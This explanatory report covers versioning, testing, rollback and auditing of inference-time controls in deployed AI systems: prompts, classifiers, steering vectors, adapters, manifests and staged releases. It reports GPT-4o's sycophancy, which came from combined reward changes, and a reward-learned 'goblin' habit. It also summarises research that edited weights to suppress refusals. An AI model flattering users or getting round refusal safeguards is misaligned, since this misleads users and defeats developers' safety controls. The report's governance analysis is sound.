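# Changing AI systems without retraining: versioning, testing, rollback and audit of inference-time controls

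## What can be changed in a deployed AI system without retraining it

A deployed AI system, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, consists of a trained model and the software that runs it. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The software determines what text reaches the model, how much computation the model can use to process it, and which answers reach the user. A developer can change the system's behaviour by changing either part.

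Retraining means any further training that produces new main weights. It includes fine-tuning, which continues training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to scores for the model's own answers. An intervention takes effect when the model runs and leaves the main weights unchanged. The deployment configuration, which some engineers call the harness, is everything that shapes an answer except the main weights. The argument for interventions is that they are easier to govern than retraining, since a developer can try one on a small share of users, keep a record of it and withdraw it quickly. How far this is true depends on what each kind of intervention does and where the developer keeps it.

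### Prompts, settings and documents

The simplest intervention is to change the system prompt, the instructions that the operator of a service places before the user's message. The model processes these instructions as part of its input, so a new sentence can alter every answer. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company, which develops the Claude models, added an instruction on 16 April 2026 to make its programming assistant Claude Code less wordy. The assistant was to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write at most 25 words between tool calls, the steps at which the model runs a command or opens a file. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April, after one test in a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop for two models.

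The reasoning-effort setting controls how long a model thinks before answering. More thinking generally improves the output but takes more time and usage. Claude Code sends the chosen level with its requests to the model. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long spells of thinking made the program look frozen. It reversed the decision on 7 April. Users could choose another level, but most kept the default, so the change affected most of them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model's weights stayed the same throughout.

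The configuration also includes ordinary program code. On 26 March Anthropic shipped a routine meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning again at every later turn, and users complained that the assistant was forgetful and repeated itself. The fault was in which parts of the conversation the software passed to the model.

A retrieval index is a searchable collection of documents. When a question comes in, the software finds relevant passages in the index and inserts them into the model's input. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose model drafts radiology reports using passages from clinical guidelines. A new edition of the guidelines can change what the system writes without any change to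 the model. The paper adds that saying a system uses retrieval is incomplete without also describing the documents, the search method and the update schedule.

### Filters and substitute models

A safeguard classifier is a separate model, or a probe on the main model's internal activity, that screens inputs or outputs and can block or reroute them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes small classifiers that detect harmful outputs and requests for restricted biology work in Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. The classifiers check everything that goes into the model, and Anthropic warns on a help page that text in a file or web search result can trigger a block even though the user never typed it.

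A fallback sends a flagged request to a different model, usually a less capable one. When a biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the software sends it to Opus 5, which can give less help to someone planning misuse. Flagged requests about offensive hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that produced it. Opus 5 also has a fallback, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged message pauses the conversation. OpenAI lets the user decide whether to switch. For some requests about cybersecurity or biology, it runs extra safety checks that can take time, and offers a retry on a faster, less capable model.

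A classifier's block can look like the model's own refusal. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, both are labelled "refusal", and a further field identifies the classifier behind a block. A developer can adjust a classifier without changing the model, but a refusal the model learned in training may need a new prompt or more training.

### Steering vectors

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, and for each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a long list of numbers, the activation, written h. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, treat this correspondence as an approximation that holds well enough to be useful. A steering vector adds such a direction while the model runs:

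h' = h + αv

Here v is the direction and α is the strength. A positive α strengthens the behaviour, a negative one weakens it, and zero leaves the model unchanged.

To compute v, a developer collects N pairs of contrasting examples, with x⁺ showing the behaviour and x⁻ its opposite. The developer runs the model on all of them, records the activation at one layer and one token position, subtracts within each pair and averages the results:

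v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

A steering vector is the model's mean activation on one set of inputs minus its mean activation on a second set. Steering with this vector does not change the model's weights. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) computes the vector this way and compares its effect with that of random vectors of the same length, to check whether the effect comes from the vector's direction or from any disturbance of that size.

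*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares three other methods. Activation Addition takes the difference between the activations for a single pair of prompts and adds it at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages the difference over many pairs and adds it at every position as the model generates text. Inference-Time Intervention works on attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, and is designed specifically to improve truthfulness.

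Steering also runs on large models. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, applied it to five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They scaled each v to length one and measured how far the models' answers to two-option questions moved as α rose. The mean slope was 0.702, and the method needed no fine-tuning or extra passes through the model. They capped α because too large a value can make the text degenerate. They rescale v, while *What Does Activation Steering Control?* adds the raw average, so the same α changes the model's activations by a different amount in each study. A usable record of a steering intervention therefore needs to include the vector, layer, position and strength. It also has to allow for side effects, because steering one behaviour can change others.

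### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of trained weights that a developer stores apart from the main weights and loads with them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a widely used design, low-rank adaptation. It takes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W' = W + BA

W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r, and A is r × k, with r far smaller than d or k. Training adjusts only A and B. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. For an input x, the layer computes Wx + BAx, and omitting BAx restores the original model.

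In GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, d can be 12,288, so a square matrix of that width holds about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, B and A together hold only 98,304. By adapting only some of the matrices, Hu and colleagues cut the file they had to store for each customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions then take up about 354 gigabytes, including the shared model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. *S-LoRA* (2023) reports that people had already created hundreds of thousands of such adapters.

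### How retraining works

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company produces a new version of the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a pre-trained base model and uses supervised fine-tuning to train it on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. During reinforcement learning, the model then generates responses to prompts, and the training process scores them and updates the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores draw on several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

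OpenAI often tests many small adjustments to this process separately and then combines them into a single updated model. The April 2025 update to its model GPT-4o combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. The updated model began to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The finished weights had no separate part that OpenAI could delete to remove that signal, and the company restored the entire previous version.

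### Weights and configuration as two variables

For a given user message, the system's output is a function f(θ, c) of the main weights θ and the deployment configuration c. Retraining replaces θ with θ′, while an intervention replaces c with c′, which may differ from c in a single line of the prompt.

The claim to be examined follows from this notation. Because the developer stores c apart from θ, the developer can handle c by itself:

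- swap c for c′ while the same weights keep running;
- compare f(θ, c) with f(θ, c′) and put a systematic difference down to the configuration, since θ is the same in both;
- record c, which consists of text, settings, code and files of modest size;
- restore an earlier c without disturbing θ.

Anthropic's products Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5*. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards for general use, and released Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

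θ and c are stored separately, but their effects on the output of f interact, so a prompt that helps one model may hurt the next. Anthropic found that its instruction on length did damage in combination with other prompt changes, and has since told its engineers to restrict model-specific changes to the model they target. The result of comparing c with c′ on θ may not hold for θ′.

### Separate files and merged weights

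The two kinds of change differ in whether the developer keeps the change as a separate object or merges it into the weights, not in whether it came from training. Adapters are produced by training, but an operator can remove one by unloading a file, which undoes only that change. A developer who has kept the previous checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) can also reverse retraining by loading it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but this undoes every change made since then, including the ones worth keeping.

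An operator can keep the same adapter separate from the model's weights or merge it into them. Hu and colleagues pointed out that an operator can compute W + BA in advance and store only the result, which then runs as fast as an ordinary model. In their measurements on a version of GPT-2, an older design that inserts extra layers slowed single short requests by 21% to 30%. *BaLoRA* (2026) still treats merging as the normal step before a model goes into use. Merging is reversible in principle, since subtracting BA gives W again, but someone must have kept A and B and know that nothing else has changed the matrix since. Leaving adapters unmerged makes the model somewhat slower but lets the operator choose a different one for each request.

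ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, set by a system prompt that asked for playful language. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures when it trained its models for this personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of goblins. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it, so the unwanted habit had entered the weights θ even though OpenAI had applied the reward under one configuration c.

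OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward from its training process. GPT-5.5 still showed the habit because its training had started before the company found the cause. OpenAI therefore added a line to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of the creatures. The habit remains in GPT-5.5's weights, and anyone can remove the line in seconds with a command OpenAI published that starts Codex without it.

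Ostermann and colleagues use reversibility as one criterion for judging adaptation methods, and consider fine-tuning hard to reverse and non-invasive methods easy. They note that researchers rarely measure reversibility because the answer often seems trivial. It probably is trivial for one prompt line or one steering vector, but less so for a product with many prompts, filters and adapters that change on different dates.

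### What ends with a request and what persists

An intervention can last for one answer or for months. Afdideh and colleagues sort 48 techniques for changing a trained model along six dimensions, including mechanism (what changes) and persistence (how long the change lasts). They call a change "session-ephemeral" if it is context that clears after the request, such as a user's prompt, and "transient" if it alters the model's internal state only while the model runs, as steering does. "Version-persistent" changes are those a developer maintains across requests, including production system prompts, document collections and stores of steering vectors. They class weight updates as permanent, whether scheduled or ad hoc, or as cumulative if the model keeps learning from new data.

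One intervention can belong to more than one of these categories. For example, a passage retrieved from a guideline leaves the model's input when the request ends, but the index it came from remains.

| Change | Mechanism | Ends with the request | Persists until someone changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Context injection | The text in the model's input | The maintained prompt |
| Reasoning effort | Inference-time search | The extra computation | The default level |
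| Retrieval index | Context injection | The inserted passages | The documents and search method |
| Steering vector | Activation-space manipulation | The shift in activations | The stored vector and its settings |
| Adapter | Parametric update | Nothing | The adapter file, or the merged weights |
| Classifier and fallback | Outside the taxonomy | The block or switch of model | The classifier and the routing rule |
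| Retraining | Parametric update | Nothing | The new main weights |

Afdideh and colleagues exclude moderation filters and similar controls because these do not modify the model's parameters, its context or the process of adapting it. They stress that the exclusion is not a judgement about regulatory relevance. It still leaves a sizeable gap for anyone overseeing a live system, where a classifier and a fallback rule can determine which model answers. Afdideh and colleagues also group adapters with full retraining in their mechanism categories, since both update parameters. They distinguish separate from merged changes under another dimension, scope, where "modular" describes a detachable addition that leaves the base model unchanged.

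Afdideh and colleagues use a vague change log entry to show why the taxonomy's vocabulary is useful. In their example, a developer records that a medical model was "fine-tuned" on recent hospital data to improve performance and take in new clinical guidelines. An auditor cannot tell from this whether the base weights changed, or whether the guidelines went into the weights or into an index. The entry rewritten in the taxonomy's terms lists an adapter on an unchanged base model and, separately, an updated collection of guidelines that the system searches when it runs. They add that such a description does not prove that the developer built the system that way.

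## Versioning: identifying exactly which configuration was live

Versioning gives each state of the configuration its own identifier and keeps old states after new ones replace them. An auditor can then tell which prompt, filter and model answered a particular user on a particular day, which even an accurate change-log entry can leave unclear. Programmers have long versioned code, usually with Git, a tool that stores each saved change (a commit) with its author, date and a short message. Deployment configurations need the same versioning plus a few extra fields, mainly because the same prompt can behave differently on another model.

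### From files to a versioned record

The developer first writes each component in a canonical form, with a fixed field order, character encoding and line ending, so that identical configurations produce identical files. Many prompts are templates with slots for values such as the current date, which the software fills in at each request. The developer versions the template because the filled-in text differs between requests.

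Each file then goes through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. A common choice, SHA-256, produces 64 hexadecimal digits, which begin 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". The function is designed to make it infeasible to find two different files with the same hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file. Anyone who has the file can recompute the hash and check it against the record.

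The developer adds a fixed identifier for the model, the author's name and the reason for the change, runs the tests on exactly these files and enters the result. An approver signs, and a pointer to the previous version completes the record. Engineers call the resulting file a manifest. Here is one for an imaginary helpdesk assistant, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
version      helpdesk-42
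previous     helpdesk-41            7c1e...
model        open-model-8b          51d0...
prompt       prompt.txt             a93f...
settings     temperature 0.2, reasoning medium
retrieval    guidelines-2026-10     0b7e...
classifier   filter-7, cutoff 0.80  e412...
author       M. Okafor
reason       new opening hours
test         suite 12: 412 of 430 passed
approver     L. Brandt
```

A comparison with the next version, which programmers call a diff, marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. The last two lines come from the prompt file itself:

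```
- version    helpdesk-42
+ version    helpdesk-43
- previous   helpdesk-41            7c1e...
+ previous   helpdesk-42            d58b...
- prompt     prompt.txt             a93f...
+ prompt     prompt.txt             26cc...
- reason     new opening hours
+ reason     answers too long on phones
- test       suite 12: 412 of 430 passed
+ test       suite 12: 409 of 430 passed

- Keep answers under 200 words.
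+ Keep answers under 100 words.
```

Comparing the text of the two versions shows that the author changed one number, but not that three more tests failed. Someone had to run the test suite to find those failures, and the suite can find only the faults it covers. The approver's name shows who accepted the result.

Public bodies may want other fields. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) proposes recording which groups wrote a prompt, the locality it is for, the value it is meant to serve and the terms of consent and access. It points out that model cards and datasheets, the usual documents about models and datasets, leave out the prompt templates that operators use.

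### Can weights have named changes?

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, argues that records of this kind suit a configuration but not weights. The paper considers a bank whose AI agents screen customers, draft credit decisions and adapt themselves when a rule changes. A bank supervisor expects every change to have a cause, a test, an approver and a way to reverse it. According to Akhtyamov, weights "cannot be diffed into named changes", because a training update shifts them continuously and does not break down into separate decisions. A configuration edit changes the text of one named unit, such as the check on who owns a company, and the bank can reverse it by restoring the old text. Akhtyamov concludes that a self-adapting system should be free to change its instructions, its tool logic and how its units fit together, while the weights stay fixed. Such a system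 cannot learn anything that these edits cannot express.

Much of what the supervisor wants is available for weights too. A developer can hash a checkpoint, attach an author and test results to it, and load the previous one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Akhtyamov's own design uses a hash to identify the fixed model. The difference is that a checkpoint has no internal divisions. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives billions of numbers with no explanation of why each one changed.

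Even that has exceptions. An adapter is a named change to the weights, and so is a steering direction that a developer builds into them. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, made changes of the form

W' = W − a·ddᵀW

where d is a direction of length one and a is the strength of the suppression. Anyone who knows d and a for each layer can state exactly how the two checkpoints differ. The researchers used this edit to suppress refusals in five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data. The average refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts fell from 90% to 6% after the edit and climbed back to 61% after supervised fine-tuning, although only about 0.1% of the training examples were refusals. After reinforcement learning on different data it stayed at 7%. Across all runs, including a second edit for shorter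 answers, training restored on average only 0.4% of what the edits had changed along the chosen directions. An auditor comparing the files would have found the edit almost intact in models that had largely gone back to refusing.

Not all configurations are readable. Steering vectors and classifiers are stored as lists of numbers, so a reviewer learns little more from comparing two versions than from comparing two model checkpoints. Akhtyamov's argument covers only text, tool logic and the arrangement of units, and even a change in plain English can surprise its author. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) ran old and new prompts from seven open-source projects to see whether the edits did what the developers intended. Four did, two made no difference to the answers, and one changed the answers in an unintended way. Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate,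 but they show that reviewers need to run an edited prompt as well as read the edit.

Akhtyamov is therefore right about attribution. Separate edits to a configuration can each be traced to an author and a reason, but adjustments blended together in a training run cannot. Predicting the effect of either kind of change requires a test.

### What a hash-chained log proves

A manifest helps an investigator only if nobody has quietly altered the series of manifests since. A hash-chained log makes such alterations detectable. The software computes a hash for every record from the record itself and the hash before it:

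hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the nth record, ‖ joins two pieces of text, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. If someone deletes record 20, changes a word in it or swaps it with record 21, the recomputed hashes stop matching from that point on. The "previous" line in the sample manifest serves the same purpose.

A person who controls the whole log can still alter a record and recompute every later hash, or delete the latest records and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. To detect this, an outside party, such as an auditor, has to hold a recent hash for comparison. A change that bypasses the log leaves no trace in it, which is why Akhtyamov's software must write the record before it deploys anything.

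In Akhtyamov's simulation, all 540 logs, with 43,814 records, passed verification. The 540 logs equal 90 runs for each of the six set-ups that proposed changes, so they apparently include the set-up without a proper admission gate, which let through 309 harmful changes. A valid chain shows that the records are complete and in order, but not that the test was any good or that the named person looked at the change. The deploying identity in these logs was a program's service account, and Akhtyamov leaves it to each institution to add human approval.

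### Recording components as a set

Suppose a product has a prompt, a reasoning setting, a retrieval index, a steering vector and a classifier, and three versions of each are live because the developer is giving changes to some users first. A request can then meet any of

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3⁵ = 243

configurations. Five separate changelogs would list 15 versions between them and could not show which five came together for a given answer. Testing components one at a time does not help much. A developer who starts from a standard configuration and varies one component at a time tests 1 + (5 × 2) = 11 configurations, and each of the other 232 differs from the standard in at least two places.

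Such interactions complicate real investigations. When Anthropic shipped its faulty deletion routine for Claude Code, it had already lowered the default reasoning effort, so either change or both could have caused a complaint about poor answers that week.

The solution is to version the whole set of components with a manifest that contains the hash of each one. The manifest's own hash then identifies one of the 243 configurations, so the software needs to store only that value with each answer. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* calls for this link between an output and the exact prompt version, and for prompt releases tied to a deployment configuration. The developer can also release whole manifests instead of individual components. With three manifests live, there are three configurations to test, but this slows down teams that want to ship their parts independently.

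### Pinned and moving model names

The model line of the manifest identifies the live model only if the name in it always refers to the same model. Providers commonly offer both dated snapshots, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", and aliases, such as "gpt-4o", which they can point to a newer model. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) warns that the weights, prompts and safety filters behind an alias can all change without notice. The product can then start to behave differently even though nothing in the customer's repository has changed.

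*LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the same group, used a tool to scan 692 open-source projects that use language models and found unpinned model names in 381 of them (55%). In a hand-checked sample, 87% of the tool's warnings about model names were correct, and it caught 86% of the real cases. It reads one file at a time, so it can raise a false alarm when a project pins the model in another file. The tool also flagged 304 projects for leaving the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, at the provider's default. The provider can change that default too, so the temperature also belongs in the manifest.

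Chenail-Larcher and colleagues recommend sending all model calls through one piece of code that accepts only pinned names, with an automatic check that rejects aliases before release. A model upgrade then becomes a visible change that someone has to make, test and, if necessary, reverse.

Even with a pinned name, a customer relies on the provider not to change the model behind it. An operator who runs an open model can hash the weights file to confirm that it hasn't changed since last month, but a customer of a hosted model receives only answers and cannot make that check. Akhtyamov lists a provider's change beneath a fixed configuration as a failure that the design does not prevent.

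### Why a control needs checking again on the next model

When the model line changes, the test results in the manifest no longer apply, even if every other hash stays the same. The reason is clearest for steering vectors, because training starts from random numbers and two runs can represent the same concept along different directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) took steering vectors from one training run and applied them to another. In a toy model whose runs shared their input and output weights, a vector kept its effect if it lay among the directions those weights fix, but the effect reversed if the vector lay mainly outside them. In Pythia-70m, a small language model whose runs shared no such weights, the reversal was general. A vector meant to reduce a behaviour in one run could therefore increase it in another.

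The paper proposes estimating the rotation R between the two models from one batch of activations and applying Rv in place of v. It predicts the same problem in any pair of independently trained large models, though its experiments cover only very small ones. Developers often build a new version by training the old one further, in which case the outcome is harder to predict. Glass and colleagues built a preference for short answers into five models before fine-tuning them. After fine-tuning, answers from Llama-3.2-3B stayed at 53 tokens, while those from SOLAR-10.7B grew from 72 to 128, about their original length. The researchers recommend retesting steered behaviour after further training.

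Retraining a model can move the internal signals that a safeguard classifier looks for, just as it can make a steering vector out of date. A classifier that reads only text will keep running, but the developer set its cutoff using text from the old model, so the cutoff may not suit the new one. Developers also edit prompts after changing models. Tafreshipour and colleagues found commit messages such as "adjust prompt for gpt-4-turbo", written after such a change. A manifest should therefore record the model on which each control passed its tests, and software can refuse to load a control whose entry names a different model from the one in use.

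### How well developers document prompt changes

Tafreshipour and colleagues traced 1,262 prompt changes in 243 public repositories up to August 2024. Of the 931 accompanying commit messages, 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt. Of those, 142 were as vague as "Update prompts", and only 62, about one in fifteen of all the messages, gave any detail on what changed or why. About 60% of the commits that changed prompts also added a feature, so their messages may have described the feature instead.

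Git had kept the old and new text in every case, but the reason for the change was missing. Test evidence was even scarcer. The researchers looked for usable tests or sample inputs in 101 projects with documented prompt changes and managed to run seven. They also confirmed 15 edits that made a prompt contradict itself. In one, a developer had cut the size of each block of generated code from 400 lines to 150 at the top of the prompt but left a request for "the next 400 lines" at the bottom.

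The sample consists of open-source Python projects and is more than two years old, so companies with a compliance department may do better today. Still, the sample shows that having a tool that can store a full record does not result in one unless someone makes the fields mandatory.

### What published system prompts reveal

Few developers let outsiders see their prompt history. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers and found that only two, Anthropic and xAI, published system prompts for their leading products.

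Anthropic posts dated prompts for the Claude website and apps, with a page for each model. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) turned them into a Git history and compared the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The new prompt added a long section against reproducing lyrics and drawing protected characters, and dropped an instruction about ending abusive conversations. Willison suspects that the lyrics section responds to a lawsuit by music publishers reported days earlier. The archive gives dates and texts but no reasons, tests or approvers, so outsiders have to guess why a prompt changed. The model and the prompt also changed together, so the comparison cannot show which of them altered the answers.

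The archive is also incomplete. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off, and it uses unpublished versions in other chats. Willison notes that the archive leaves out Claude Code, so it could not have shown that product's short-lived length limit. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool for ending conversations, the model described rules for it that are in a separate block, which the software adds after the core prompt.

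*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) estimated how much Anthropic's published prompts leave out by comparing five of them with leaked versions for the same models. The published texts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Most of the extra text concerned tools, so someone who read only the published versions would get the wrong idea of what a Claude prompt mostly contains. Safety policy took up about 35% of the published words and 9% of the leaked ones, according to a rough automatic classifier that was right on 35 of 48 test passages. Nobody has verified the leaks, but four of the five contained at least 76% of the five-word sequences in the published text.

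xAI keeps its prompts in a public Git repository, where individual corrections are visible. In July 2025, as Willison (2025) recorded, the company added an instruction that Grok should not trust outside sources about its own identity, and later extended it with the words "even when asked". The repository has not always matched the live system. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, observed that a line xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts that month appeared nowhere in the published history. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. In September 2026 xAI's GitHub page showed changes to other projects from that month, but the last update to the Grok prompts dated from 18 November 2025. Either the prompts had stayed the same for almost ten months or the repository had stopped tracking them,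 and an outsider cannot tell which without a hash from the running system.

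## Testing a change on a fraction of users before full release

In the sample manifest above, version 43 of an imaginary helpdesk assistant cut the word limit from 200 to 100 and failed three more tests than version 42. The approver could not tell from those figures how customers would react to the shorter answers. A developer can find out by releasing the change in stages, to more people each time, and stopping if the results are bad.

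### From saved questions to live users

The developer starts with an offline evaluation, running both versions on the same n = 430 saved questions. The old version passes 412 and version 43 passes 409. These totals don't show how many answers changed, since version 43 may have spoiled three, or spoiled 20 and repaired 17. Suppose it repaired b = 5 and spoiled c = 8. The net change in the pass rate is (b − c)/n = −3/430, or −0.7 percentage points. Its standard error is about √(b + c)/n, or 0.8 points, so chance could easily account for the difference.

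Good offline scores do not guarantee good results with users, so they do not replace a live test. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares offline and live results for 20 versions of a system that suggests edits while a programmer types. Users tended to dismiss suggestions more often from versions that scored higher on one benchmark. The rank correlation between score and dismissal rate was 0.84 in the project's first phase and 0.60 in its second, though these figures are rough because each phase had at most ten experiments.

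Before any customer sees version 43, the developer can run it in shadow mode. The software sends version 43 copies of live requests and stores its answers, while customers see only version 42's answers. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) describes how the game platform Roblox ran a new search model this way for a week and checked its speed and reliability. Roblox then gave one of the model's functions to 10% of users for four days, with another 10% as the comparison group. Users with the function played 0.34% more games found through search.

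Shadow mode is also useful for testing safeguards. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports on a monitor meant to catch fabricated text in an AI agent's output. On its first day, the monitor raised a false alarm about a star-rating field that legitimately repeats in about ten sources. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then raised no alarms during a 26-day trial. Had it been live, the same false alarm would have recurred daily. The lack of alarms does not show that the monitor would catch a real fabrication, so the developers relied on offline cases to test that. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow mode for high-risk clinical uses, where a full randomised trial may not be feasible.

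Users don't see the answers in shadow mode, so it can't show how they react. It is also hard to use with agents, because a second copy cannot safely edit the same files or send the same emails. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI replays past conversations instead. The researchers keep each conversation up to a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next answer. For coding agents, another model simulates the tools' responses. When that model could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and past tool responses, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated run for the real one in 49.5% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

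In the staged release, version 43 goes to perhaps 1% of customers, then 10%, then half, and the developer pauses at each step to look for errors and complaints. The developer should compare these customers with those who still have version 42 on the same days, because last month's figures make a poor baseline. Williams and colleagues found that a typical category of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one GPT-5 model than between one model and the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. *RAW* (2026), which presents a method for measuring how refusals affect users, drew on chat logs in which the refusal rate tripled within the collection period. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that a model retrained in response to such a shift may have learned from the corrupted data that caused the alarm.

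An A/B test assigns users to two versions at random so that the comparison is fair. The Copilot team runs most of its tests for at least seven days, to cover both weekdays and weekends, and checks that each group received its intended share of users. It decides beforehand which measurements should improve and which must not get worse, and it delays release if the results are too uncertain to rule out harm. In one test, the team removed a 200-millisecond delay before stored suggestions appear. Dismissals rose by 14.4%, give or take 25.9 points. That range includes both a useful fall and a serious rise, so the team kept the delay.

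### One stored change or many merged ones

The Copilot project also shows that keeping a change separate from the weights helps a developer isolate its effects. The team tested a setting that stops a suggestion from reappearing in another visual form after the user has ignored it. Dismissed suggestions per user fell by 22.4% (95% confidence interval 13.5% to 31.3%), and the wait for a suggestion grew by 4.3%. The team could attribute both results to the setting because the groups with and without it had the same model and the same other settings.

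The same team put 24 retrained candidates through A/B tests. Randomisation measures the total effect of a retrained model as reliably as it measures the effect of a setting, but it does not show how much each change to the training data, scoring or method contributed. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* states that its comparisons do not isolate any single training change. To isolate one, the team would have to train another model without it, whereas a developer can test a prompt line by deleting it and running the system again.

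Testing parts separately can mislead, because the parts interact. When the team replaced the old models with its final model alone, dismissals rose by 12.2%. In another experiment, it replaced them with the same model plus four changes to the surrounding software, and dismissals fell by 10.1%. Testing only the model would have wrongly suggested that the full change would increase dismissals. The last test before release therefore has to use the whole manifest, exactly as it will ship.

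Separate changes also make it easy to test too many things. The 10.1% fall had a p-value of 0.045, just under the usual limit of 0.05, but the team checked 12 measurements. If nothing had changed and the measurements were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Dividing the limit by 12 gives a stricter limit of 0.004, which the result doesn't meet. The risk of a false alarm is even higher for a developer who tries twenty prompts in a week.

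### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose that p₁ is the rate of harmful answers under the old version and p₂ the rate under the new one. Each group then needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent conversations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call the power of the test. For a rise from 0.10% to 0.15%:

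n = 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001498) / 0.0005² ≈ 78,000

The developer would expect about 78 harmful answers in one group and 118 in the other. If a service has a million conversations a day and sends 1% of them to each version, it needs eight days to collect that many.

Real rates are often lower. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 and its successor, GPT-5.4, produced disallowed content in ChatGPT. The table below shows two of their categories. The formula gives the sample size an A/B test would have needed to detect the difference between the two models in each category.

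| Harmful answers | Rate before | Rate after | Needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.10% | 0.15% | 78,000 |
| The same rise at a tenth of the rate | 0.010% | 0.015% | 785,000 |
| Hate, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.0178% | 0.0390% | 99,000 |
| Harassment, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.0560% | 0.0634% | 1.7 million |

These figures are minimums because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. *RAW* notes that repeated users are the rule in production logs and advises operators to allow for this when they calculate errors. If each user has m conversations with a correlation of ρ between them, the required sample size grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, 78,000 becomes about 110,000.

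Labelling errors increase the required sample further. Reading 156,000 conversations by hand is impractical, so a classifier has to pick out the harmful answers. If it catches all of them but also wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones, false alarms outnumber true cases by about ten to one in the old version, and the number of conversations needed per group rises from 78,000 to about 710,000.

### Harms too rare for an A/B test

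Suppose the test finds no cases of some severe harm in n conversations. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the highest rate reasonably compatible with finding no cases. For n = 78,000, this is 0.0038%, or one conversation in 26,000. A service with a million conversations a day could therefore have up to 38 cases a day even though the test found none.

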